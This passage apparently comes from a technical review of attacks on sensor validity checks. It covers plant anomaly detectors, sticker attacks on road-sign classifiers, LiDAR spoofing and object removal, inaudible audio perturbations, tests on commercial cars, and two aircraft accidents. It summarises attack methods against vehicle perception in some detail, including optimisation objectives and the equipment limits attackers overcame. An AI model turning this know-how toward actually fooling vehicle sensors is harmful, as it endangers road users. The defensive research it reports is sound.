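The 11 detectors could each raise a false alarm on 0.1% of samples, or about three a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. They belong to four families. Classical detectors use established statistical methods, neural detectors use neural networks, dependency detectors learn which channels vary together, and causal detectors try to learn which channels influence which others. Blakely could apply seven disturbances to both processes. For six of them, the table gives the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged, with the simulator first and the sodium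 facility second.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 |
| Small changes to settings | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.09 |
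| Gradual loss of precision | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Sensor drift | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.17 |

At the sodium facility, the best neural detector flagged only 10% of samples from a drifting sensor, although tests on the simulator might have led an engineer to expect 100%. The dependency detectors did as badly on most disturbances. The classical detectors did worse than on the simulator for only one disturbance, the oscillating flow, where their detection rate fell from 100% to 6%.

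A low detection rate per sample can still be useful if the disturbance lasts. A detector that checks every sample and flags 10% of them would raise about 12 alarms during an hour of drift, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours in normal operation. The classical scores look better than an operator could expect from a single detector, because the table shows the best of four for each disturbance. Running all four could cause up to 12 false alarms a day.

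A plant might still want several detectors, because one can miss faults that another catches. One of the classical detectors measures how quickly readings change, so it cannot detect a constant offset, which does not change the difference between successive readings. When Blakely shifted related channels by a fixed amount, this detector did no better than chance at the sodium facility. It also rated stuck sensors as more normal than working ones, because a stuck sensor has no noise. Detectors that use the level of the readings caught the stuck sensors easily.

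The disturbance that moved related channels together was meant to preserve their physical relations, yet the best classical detector caught all of it in both processes. The altered readings were consistent with one another but far from the usual operating point. Such detection works well at a facility that rarely changes state. About 96% of the segments in the sodium facility's record were steady, and none was a startup or shutdown. A plant that often changes state would produce similar readings in normal operation, and the alarms might resemble those in Melbourne during the pandemic. Blakely expects neural networks could do better than the classical methods in such a plant, but did not test this.

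The table leaves out the seventh disturbance, a replay of earlier readings, because no detector caught it in either process. Old readings from the same plant are feasible, and when the process is steady they look much like the live ones. Pedestrian counts vary more from hour to hour and day to day. When the attacker in the Melbourne study replayed old counts at five counters, the detector with the conservation law took a median of 15 hours to raise an alarm.

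The ranking of the detectors carried over from the simulator to the facility better than their detection rates did. With all four severity levels combined and the same false-alarm limit, about 22% of detector pairs switched order. When Blakely used only the main severity level, the agreement was weaker and could easily have been due to chance, so a simulator seems to be at best a rough guide to which detector to buy.

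The two processes differ in their equipment, instruments and noise as well as in whether they are simulated, so the comparison cannot show why the detection rates fell. Blakely cites a benchmark by Hartung and colleagues that tested 30 detectors on ordinary faults instead of attacks. Scores at two real pilot plants were also much lower than those researchers commonly publish for the Tennessee Eastman simulator. This makes a general gap between simulated and real processes more plausible, but the pilot plants also ran different processes from the simulated one. A cleaner test would compare a plant with a simulation of the same plant.

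Even the perfect scores at the sodium facility are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against an adaptive attacker, because none of Blakely's disturbances responded to the detector. The detectors had also been trained on undisturbed data from the same periods, which may have made the disturbances easier to spot. Measuring an attack margin there would require a search for the worst undetected damage, with and without the facility's own balance laws. In Melbourne such searches took 56 hours on one consumer graphics card, so computing power need not be the obstacle. Building a model of the facility that can estimate the damage would probably be harder.

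## Laboratory experiments with cameras, laser scanners and microphones

In the studies of pedestrian counts and plant data, researchers wrote false numbers directly into recordings. An attacker without access to the data has to go through the sensor, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or shining a laser at a scanner. The physics of the sensor therefore limits the altered input even before any validity check. Researchers have measured how much protection this limit gives, mostly for the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars.

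### Cameras and the dispute over road signs

A camera has a limited number of pixels, and random noise makes each pixel's value vary slightly from one picture to the next. Many adversarial examples for digital images depend on changes so small that a camera might not register them on a real object. Distance removes more detail. If a mark on a sign is eight pixels wide from 5 feet away, it is only one pixel wide from 40 feet. The viewing angle distorts the marks, and the light changes their colours. The attacker can use only colours that a printer can reproduce, and can alter the sign but not the trees and sky behind it.

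In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether these obstacles were enough to protect a car. Kurakin and colleagues had found that a classifier could still mislabel printed adversarial examples photographed with a phone camera. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles, and that an alteration that works in one picture fails in most others. They concluded that the car should still read the sign correctly most of the time.

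Two groups answered this by building the variation into the search. Athalye and colleagues looked for alterations that fool a classifier across a range of simulated views, and tested them on small 3D-printed objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered full-size road signs, and used real photographs taken under different conditions as well as simulated changes. Their search looks for the alteration $\delta$ that minimises

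$$\lambda\|M_x\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M_x\delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The last term is the average of the loss $J$ over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign, and it is small when the classifier $f$ gives the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ in most of them. $T_i$ turns and scales the alteration to match each picture, and the mask $M_x$ confines it to chosen parts of the sign. The non-printability score, NPS, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

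$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the alteration and $P$ is the set of printable colours. If a colour is exactly printable, one factor in its product is zero, so it adds no penalty. The search therefore includes the physical limits, just as constraint-aware attacks on tabular data include the rules of the domain.

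The group's first classifier recognised 17 common US road signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The group put stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 pictures with a set of black and white stickers, and in 10 of 15 with stickers that imitated graffiti.

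Next, the group filmed the sign from a car that started about 250 feet away and approached at no more than 20 miles per hour. With the black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier labeled it a speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while it classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A majority vote over the approach would also have given the wrong answer, then. Some of the margins were narrow, however. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

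In the experiment, a person cropped each picture around the sign, which made this step easier than it would be on the road. With partly random cropping, the share of pictures given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on average, although 90% still received some wrong label. A car must also find the sign in the whole scene with a program called an object detector. Lu and colleagues had tested detectors. Eykholt and colleagues left them out of this experiment but reported a successful attack on one in a separate note.

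The dispute established that changes in distance and angle spoil many alterations, but that an attacker who plans for these changes can find one that works during most of a car's approach. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on physical noise. A validity check can't reject the altered sign as impossible either, because the stickers are physically on the sign and the camera records them correctly. The dispute did not settle whether a car on sale would act on the wrong label, or whether self-driving cars were safe.

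### What a laser scanner can record

Laser scanners, known as LiDAR, give a validity check more to work with, because the distances they measure have to fit together. A scanner sends out short pulses of light in known directions and times the reflections. If a reflection arrives after a time $t$, the object lies at a distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 centimetres. The scanner combines its measurements into a cloud of points, and a detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian in it.

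Such a scanner could never produce most of the point clouds that a computer can store. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, list three constraints on false points. Scanners in cars often keep only the strongest reflection of each pulse, so each ray can hold at most one point. The points must also lie at the fixed vertical angles of the beams. One common model has 64 beams between 24.8 degrees below the horizontal and 2 degrees above it, with gaps of a third or half a degree. At 20 metres, a half-degree gap is about 17 centimetres, and no point can lie inside it. Finally, attackers could place false points only within about 10 degrees horizontally, because of the limits of their lasers rather than the scanner.

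The group tried to hide cars from a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images. They added false points above each car's roof in recorded data. Every point had to stay on its laser ray, so the attack could adjust only its distance. The detector missed 39% of the cars with 20 false points and 99% with 200, although the camera images were unaltered. Adjusting 200 distances still gave the attacker plenty of freedom. The attacker knew the detector's internal parameters, and the group did not test the false points with a real laser.

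### Occlusion as a validity check

A solid object also blocks the scanner's view of whatever is behind it (occlusion). Attackers had exploited detectors that ignore occlusion. In 2019, Cao and colleagues used only 60 false points to make one detector report a car just ahead, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) investigated why so few points were enough.

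A laser scanner can record few points from a real car if the car is far away or partly hidden. The group took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to between 5 and 8 metres in front of the scanner, with nothing in the way. Three detectors of different designs still recognised all of them, with almost unchanged confidence scores. The same happened with 100 distant cars. The detectors accepted a sparse set of points as a car without checking whether distance or an obstruction could explain the missing points. An attacker could therefore imitate a partly hidden car in open space. With more than 60 false points, this worked over 80% of the time.

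The group's defence, CARLO, uses two occlusion tests on each box that a detector draws. For the more accurate test, it divides the box $B$ into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that light has passed through:

$$f_B = \frac{\text{number of empty cells in } B}{\text{number of cells in } B}$$

A real car blocks the light, so few of its cells are known to be empty, whereas a sparse fake leaves most of them empty. The share of cells known to be empty did not overlap between real and fake cars, even with some allowance for badly placed boxes. However, the test took about 100 milliseconds per car, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

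The faster test considers all the points in the cone of rays that runs from the scanner through the box. It calculates the share of them that lie behind the box:

$$g_B = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{before}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

Suppose 2,000 rays point at a fake car made of 60 points and the other 1,940 hit something further away. Then $g_B$ is 1,940/2,000, or 0.97, whereas a real car lets only a few rays through. In practice, reflections from the road make the difference less clear. CARLO therefore uses the fast test for obvious cases and the slow one for the rest, and takes 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

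CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. It caught about 95% of the fake cars that the detectors had accepted, and at least 99.5% of the cars it flagged were fake. The 99.5% figure depends on how common fakes are, and in this test every scan contained one. If the scanner makes ten scans per second, one mistake in 200 would mean rejecting a real car up to about three times a minute. Sun and colleagues found that all the real cars CARLO rejected were at least 40 metres away, too far to affect the vehicle's immediate decisions. CARLO also removed some of the detectors' own errors, such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

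Attacks also failed when the attacker knew about CARLO and tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. But this attacker could only rotate and shift the whole pattern of points. In all its tests, the group assumed at most 200 false points, the most that its own equipment could produce reliably.

The group also tried training detectors to account for occlusion. Adding fake cars to the training data reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% for one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% for another, and both became much worse at finding real cars that were mostly hidden. A new design lowered the average success rate to 2.3% but also slightly reduced accuracy on real cars. It first processes the scene from the scanner's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears next to whatever hides it, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle.

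*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) used motion as a further check. A neural network predicts from earlier scans where vehicles should be, and the system flags any car that the detector finds somewhere else. It detected more than 98% of fake cars on the paper's main measure, though the paper also reports a recall of 91%.

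Each fake in that test appeared in a single scan and had no history. An attacker could give a fake a history by keeping it in place for several scans. The check could also reject real people. On average, the prediction matched only slightly more than half of the area in a pedestrian's box, and the system treats anything below half as suspicious. A child who steps out from between parked cars also has little history. Such a reading is unusual but possible, and discarding it would be especially dangerous.

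### Newer scanners and better lasers

Sun's group and most others had tested only one scanner, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine scanners. The team first improved the attacker's equipment and made the VLP-16 register more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees, enough to imitate all the points of a nearby car.

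The improvement matters for occlusion checks because a complete fake car replaces the reflections from everything behind it, so its box looks as solid as a real car's. Sato and colleagues argue that defences like CARLO may fail for this reason. The attacker can now satisfy the law of occlusion, just as an attacker at the three-pipe junction who controls enough meters can keep the readings balanced. Individual points were still typically about 10 centimetres out of place, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. A strict motion check might detect such shifts, unless better equipment reduces them.

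The study measured false points on seven of the nine scanners, and the attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Some scanners fire at slightly random intervals, so an attacker cannot predict when to send a false pulse, and the points end up at the wrong distances. The Hesai XT32 appears to mark its pulses so it can recognise their reflections, a method called pulse fingerprinting. The VLP-32c fires two beams at once, so each false pulse creates two points at the same distance. Manufacturers probably added random timing and fingerprinting mainly to stop neighbouring scanners from interfering with each other.

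| Scanner | Feature that disrupts false points | Typical distance error from random timing | False points recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | None | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | Two beams at once | None | 9,711 |
| Helios | Random timing | 1.5 m | 3,203 |
| L515 | Random timing | 7.5 m | 321 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 26 m | 19,182 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 33 m | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | None | 113 |

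The number of false points alone is a poor measure of the danger. The Horizon recorded the most, but they were scattered over tens of metres. The OS1-32 recorded very few, mainly because it uses an unusual wavelength and the group had no suitable laser for it. The two scanners missing from the table also have random timing or simultaneous beams.

The group then simulated how detectors would respond to these distorted fakes. Without random timing, a fake car fooled five detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%. The results depended heavily on training data, however. When one detector design was trained on five different datasets, the attack's average success rates were 10%, 16%, 30%, 90% and 100%. Random timing distorts the shape of a fake car, so it protects a vehicle only if the detector relies on that shape. The most vulnerable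 version could report a car from as few as 10 of its points.

Removing a real object is easier than adding a fake one. A fake car needs points at particular distances, but a real car can disappear if its points end up anywhere else. The limit of one return per ray helps the attacker, because a strong false reflection replaces the true one. Sato and colleagues found that removal remained possible on several newer scanners despite their random timing. In an outdoor test, a detector lost five real cars for more than ten seconds. Fingerprinting protected the XT32 much better, and the attack removed only about 2% of the targeted points.

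A validity check might flag the scan, since even an empty road would reflect the scanner's light. But rejecting the scan doesn't reveal what is in front of the vehicle. The vehicle would have to rely on other sensors or stop, and stopping may be what the attacker wanted.

### Attacks on a moving vehicle

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the laser scanner on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour from up to 110 metres away. They hid an object in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 metres from it, which they give as the braking distance at that speed. The car takes about five seconds to cover the 90 metres between those two distances. Earlier laser experiments, which involved some of the same researchers, had used stationary or very slow targets at most 15 metres away. Aiming at a small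 scanner on a fast car is harder, and many people had expected this to limit the danger outside a laboratory.

A revised attack also overcame fingerprinting. It removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on all three commercial scanners tested. The group then attacked a vehicle running Autoware.ai, a widely used open-source driving program, and the vehicle crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. However, the road was straight and flat, and the attacker knew the scanner's height.

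Manufacturers could use more elaborate fingerprints, but Sato and colleagues point out that these need more light. Twice as many pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and manufacturers, unlike attackers, have to avoid that. Dividing a fixed amount of power among more pulses would shorten the scanner's range.

### A benchmark that simulates the attacks

Few laboratories can repeat these experiments, so Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *ATLAS* using recordings from real roads. Their June 2026 benchmark contains more than 460,000 scans from 195 drives, and they tested nine detectors on it. Each fake car is made of points recorded from a real car. It is placed 15 to 20 metres ahead and stays for 32 scans, or about three seconds.

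To enforce occlusion, the program sorts all points by ray, using 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beam angles. If a false point lies behind every real point on its ray, the program deletes it, so a fake car cannot appear behind a wall. If the false point is the nearest, the program deletes the real points behind it, but in 1% of cases it keeps one as a second echo.

These rules don't make the fake car solid. In the easiest setting it has only 100 to 200 points, and rays that pass between them still hit the background. CARLO checks for this, but none of the nine detectors did. The fake cars fooled them in 7% to 54% of cases, most often when the fakes had many points and stayed at a fixed place on the road. The detector that failed most often lost only 0.3 points on the standard accuracy score, so an evaluator using that score alone would have missed the problem.

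Removal succeeded in 50% to 100% of the scans in which the simulated laser worked, but the laser did not always work. Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary data resisted removal better but were fooled more often by fake cars. Sun's group had seen a similar pattern in 2020, when their attack succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate during training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method is responsible. To add training examples, engineers copy the points of a car from one recording and paste them into another, often ignoring occlusion. The detector then learns to accept cars that could not be there. Infeasible samples can make a model more robust if their labels train it to ignore an alteration, but these labels train the detector to treat the pasted points as a real car. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When the group gave one detector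 a memory of its recent scans, the detector resisted removal attacks better but usually became slightly easier to fool with fake cars.

The group has not yet tested its rankings against real lasers. The figures for fake cars also assume that the attacker can predict when the scanner fires, so they are of little use for judging scanners with random timing. On the other hand, the benchmark uses at most 1,000 false points, far fewer than the best equipment can produce.

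The survey *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) covers 19 physical attacks on LiDAR, including some that use specially shaped objects instead of lasers. Such an object reflects the scanner's own pulses and blocks the view behind it. Random timing, fingerprinting and occlusion checks don't filter it out because it is real, so defending against it requires a better detector or another kind of sensor.

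### Microphones and the limits of hearing

The useful limits on adversarial sounds depend partly on human hearing. People hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, and a loud sound can mask, or hide, a quieter one of similar frequency. Speech-recognition programs usually take 16,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. Within that range, a microphone can still record sounds that masking hides from people, and attackers have used such sounds to make a program transcribe a command that nobody nearby would notice.

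In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) remove these sounds before recognition. Their filter estimates which parts of a recording a person could hear and deletes the rest, much as music compression does. They also trained the recognition program on filtered speech, so it does not depend on the missing parts. If $F$ is the filter and an attacker's change $\delta$ is completely inaudible, then ideally

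$$F(x + \delta) = F(x),$$

and the program receives the same input as before.

This defence differs from the checks on laser scanners because the sounds it deletes are physically possible. It also corrects the input instead of rejecting it, which avoids false alarms. In the group's tests, an adaptive attacker could still fool the program but had to use sounds that people could hear. Volunteers recruited online confirmed in a listening test that the altered recordings were clearly noisier.

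The filter therefore makes attacks easier to notice but doesn't prevent them. That helps only if someone is in the room and finds the noise suspicious. A listener may hear the noise without understanding the command hidden in it, and take it for a poor recording.

### Which limits last

Several limits on attacks against laser scanners seemed physical but came from the attackers' equipment. The number of false points attackers could inject rose from about 10 in 2017 to 200 in 2020, and later to more than 6,000. The horizontal range of the attacks grew from 10 degrees to more than 80, and the speed of the targets from 5 to 60 kilometres per hour. Fingerprinting limited one removal attack to 2% of points, but a later attack removed 96%. A safety case that relies on any of these limits should record when the limit was measured.

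A sharper camera can help an attacker because it records finer marks from further away, which gives the attacker more ways to alter a sign.

The speed of light sets a firmer limit on where an attacker can create false points. An attacker who waits for a scanner's pulse before replying can only create points at least as far away as the attacker's own device, because the light has to travel there and back. To place a fake car any nearer, the attacker has to predict when the scanner will fire. Truly random timing would prevent this, but today's scanners vary their timing only within a narrow range, equivalent to as little as 1.5 metres of distance in the Helios. Random timing protects against false objects at chosen distances but not against the removal of real ones.

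Occlusion is an equally permanent constraint, but an attacker with enough false points can satisfy it. An occlusion check therefore raises the number of points an attacker needs for a nearby car from about 60 to perhaps 2,000. No published attack could produce that many in 2020, but it was feasible by 2023.

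## Observations of commercial vehicles and reports of aircraft accidents

The dispute over road signs did not settle whether a commercial car would act on a wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked their own classifiers, but a commercial car also has software that controls when a sign appears on the driver's display and for how long. Manufacturers keep this software secret, so researchers can only put altered signs in front of a car and watch the display. Investigators can learn much more after an aircraft accident, because they have the recorded sensor readings and the manufacturer's help in reconstructing how the computers processed them.

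### Altered signs in front of four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They found only two earlier studies of this kind of attack that had included a commercial car, each with a single model. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from an object detector: RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE. All three had worked on detectors other than the one they were designed for. Attackers need this when the target's software is secret.

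None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with the inventors' advice. When they repeated the original tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and their version of SIB did better.

The group put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past them at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five functions to attack. The group designed each of the three attacks against two public detectors, giving 30 combinations of function, attack and detector, and drove past three times for each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and while passing a speed limit sign.

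The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and two succeeded on all three drives, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not seen. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognises both kinds of sign, and every attack on that car's speed-limit function failed. FTE failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

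The two averages measure slightly different things. The earlier studies mostly counted camera frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted drives on which the whole system missed it. Three drives per combination also leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that works on 63% of drives would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that works on 37% would succeed three times in a row equally often. But 28 combinations failed on every drive, so it is very unlikely that many of these attacks work on as many as 63% of drives.

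Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which seems too high. They name five models but, to protect the manufacturers, do not reveal which one they left out. The estimate still includes all five brands. If the missing brand is Toyota, the largest of them, the share falls to about 19%. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested.

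### Sign memory

The group investigated the low success rate and found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the empty spot, the three cars behaved on every drive as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

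Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the car needs to recognise it only once during the approach. It has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a false sign appear, which then needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car can recognise a sign over a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store it. The approach then contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

moments at which the car could store the sign. If an attack succeeds at each moment with probability $x$, independently of the others, its chances over the whole approach are

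$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

If a vehicle looks for a sign at 20 independent moments during an approach, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment keeps it hidden throughout about 12% of approaches, because $0.9^{20}$ is about 0.12. An attack that makes a false sign appear with 10% probability at each moment succeeds at least once on about 88% of approaches, since $1 - 0.9^{20}$ is about 0.88.

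Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to academic detectors, using a separate value of $x$ for each range of distances and averaging over several speeds and storage times. The table compares the results with those from the car tests. The last two columns are averages over six detectors that the attacker had not seen.

| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars | Frames in which academic detectors missed the sign | Calculated success rate with sign memory |
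|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Full knowledge of the detector did not always help much. With it, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its calculated success rate was only 6.6% because the attack was weak between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. The SIB attack that makes a sign appear had a calculated success rate of 87.6% with full knowledge and 64.2% without it, although it fooled the detectors in fewer frames than the SIB attack that hides a sign.

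The calculation probably understates the danger of hiding a stop sign, because it counts an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs more than 10 metres to stop, even with hard braking, so if it first recognised the sign from 10 metres away, it could not stop in time.

The moments are also not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If success at every moment depended on the same conditions, a sign hidden 90% of the time at each moment could stay hidden throughout 90% of approaches. The true figure for 20 moments therefore lies between 12% and 90%.

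The slow driving may also have made the cars look safer. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 miles per hour and just over 2 seconds at 30. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, and an attack works 90% of the time at each moment, the formula gives the attack a 24% chance of success at 5 miles per hour and a 79% chance at 30.

### What the tests on cars leave open

Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The car without memory resisted every attack on it, while the function that two attacks defeated had memory. If each one-second moment were independent, an attack would have to hide the sign in more than 98% of them to have even a 50% chance of succeeding on three slow drives in a row. Either the two successful sets of stickers worked almost perfectly on that car, or the moments were far from independent.

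Wang and colleagues inferred the memory from the cars' behaviour, and the display reveals little about the processing that precedes it. When an attack failed, the detector may have read the altered sign correctly throughout, memory may have preserved a single correct reading, or another step in the software may have corrected the result. The group also could not explain why one car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or that it may use an older design.

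Sign memory keeps any reading the car has accepted, even from a false sign that appears for one second, without checking whether the reading could be true. The group tried only hiding attacks on the cars, where memory helps the driver. It did not try attacks that make a false sign appear, where memory helps the attacker, or attacks that turn one sign into another, as Eykholt's group had done with the stop sign. The success of sign-changing attacks would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one.

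The attacker in these tests was also weak. The stickers were made using public detectors, and the group did not adjust them after seeing how a car responded. Someone who bought the same model of car could test hundreds of designs in private and use only the best.

A car could compare each sign with a map and ignore any sign that the map does not contain. None of the four cars in the experiment applies this rule strictly, because all of them displayed signs that the researchers had just put on a roof, which no map could have included. A strict rule would make cars ignore temporary signs at roadworks, which is a good reason not to use one. The researchers also looked through the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera. Some of those cars may still use other sources, because manuals are not complete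 technical descriptions.

### A filter with a gap: Qantas flight 72

Accident reports describe validity checks in much more detail. The accidents below involved no attacker, and the software at fault was conventional flight-control software, not machine learning. They are relevant because the computers, like any system with a validity check, had to determine which sensor readings to accept.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false values. Each unit reports, among other things, the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down to prevent it. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The movement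 threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The computers had a more thorough check than most of those in the experiments on network and plant data. They compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one unit's angle differed from the middle value by more than a set limit for over a second, they stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

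A second rule dealt with shorter errors. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle of the three values wrong too. If the value from unit 1 or 2 suddenly moved away from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then took the next average as valid without comparing the units again.

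These rules could handle a unit that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, because the computers would reject the unit after one second, before the hold ended. They could also handle a single short spike, which would be over before the hold ended. But if a first spike lasted less than a second and a second was present when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second spike.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3° and spikes of 50.6°. When the hold ended, the computers averaged the two:

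$$\frac{50.6^\circ + 2.3^\circ}{2} \approx 26^\circ$$

They responded by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° to bring the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's control stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its original height.

Averaging also hid the error from the computers' range test, which switched off the stall protection if the angle they were using fell outside −10° to 30°. The false reading was far outside this range, but the average of the false and true readings was inside it.

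The gap resembles the one in Zahumenský's rate test, which rejects a lasting false temperature only once. In both cases, a rule for returning to normal operation causes a false reading to be accepted. A tester can find such a gap only by trying sequences of readings, because each reading in the Qantas sequence would have been harmless on its own.

A further layer of checking did not prevent a second dive less than three minutes later. Each flight computer performs its calculations twice, in two separate channels, and hands over its task to another computer if the results differ for too long. The channels read the sensors at slightly different times, so the spikes made them disagree, and the first computer handed over control of the elevators. This handover protects against a broken computer, but all the computers used the same flawed rules, so the one that took over responded to the same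 false readings by commanding the second dive.

The ATSB describes the filter as generally very effective, and this was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during the aircraft's development had missed the problem. According to the ATSB (2011), the manufacturer has since redesigned the rules so that false data from any one of the three units cannot affect the result.

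Rarity is a reasonable defence against random faults, and aviation regulators allow for it by setting a maximum probability for each level of harm. Rarity does not protect against an adaptive attacker, because someone who could write false values into one of the units and knew about the 1.2-second hold could time the second spike correctly every time.

### A missing comparison: Lion Air flight 610

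Ten years later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a function in its flight-control software acted on a false angle of attack without checking it against a second sensor. The crash killed all 189 people on board. It happened about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* by the ATSB, which assisted the Indonesian investigation.

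The day before the accident, engineers had replaced the sensor on the left side of the aircraft. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the replacement read 21° too high and that the test after installation had not detected the error. On the accident flight, the left and right sensors differed by about 21° until the recording ended. At one point the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°.

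The function, called MCAS, brings the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand, the wing flaps are retracted and the angle of attack is high. Boeing designed it to rely on a single sensor. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the final report lists this reliance as one of nine contributing factors. KNKT considers the function's design and certification inadequate.

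Neither a range test nor a rate-of-change test would have reliably caught this error. An angle of 18° is high but possible, and a constant error does not make a reading change faster. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the error at once. With only two sensors, a computer cannot determine which is wrong, just as the residual at the three-pipe junction could not identify the faulty meter. But the function could have stopped acting until the sensors agreed.

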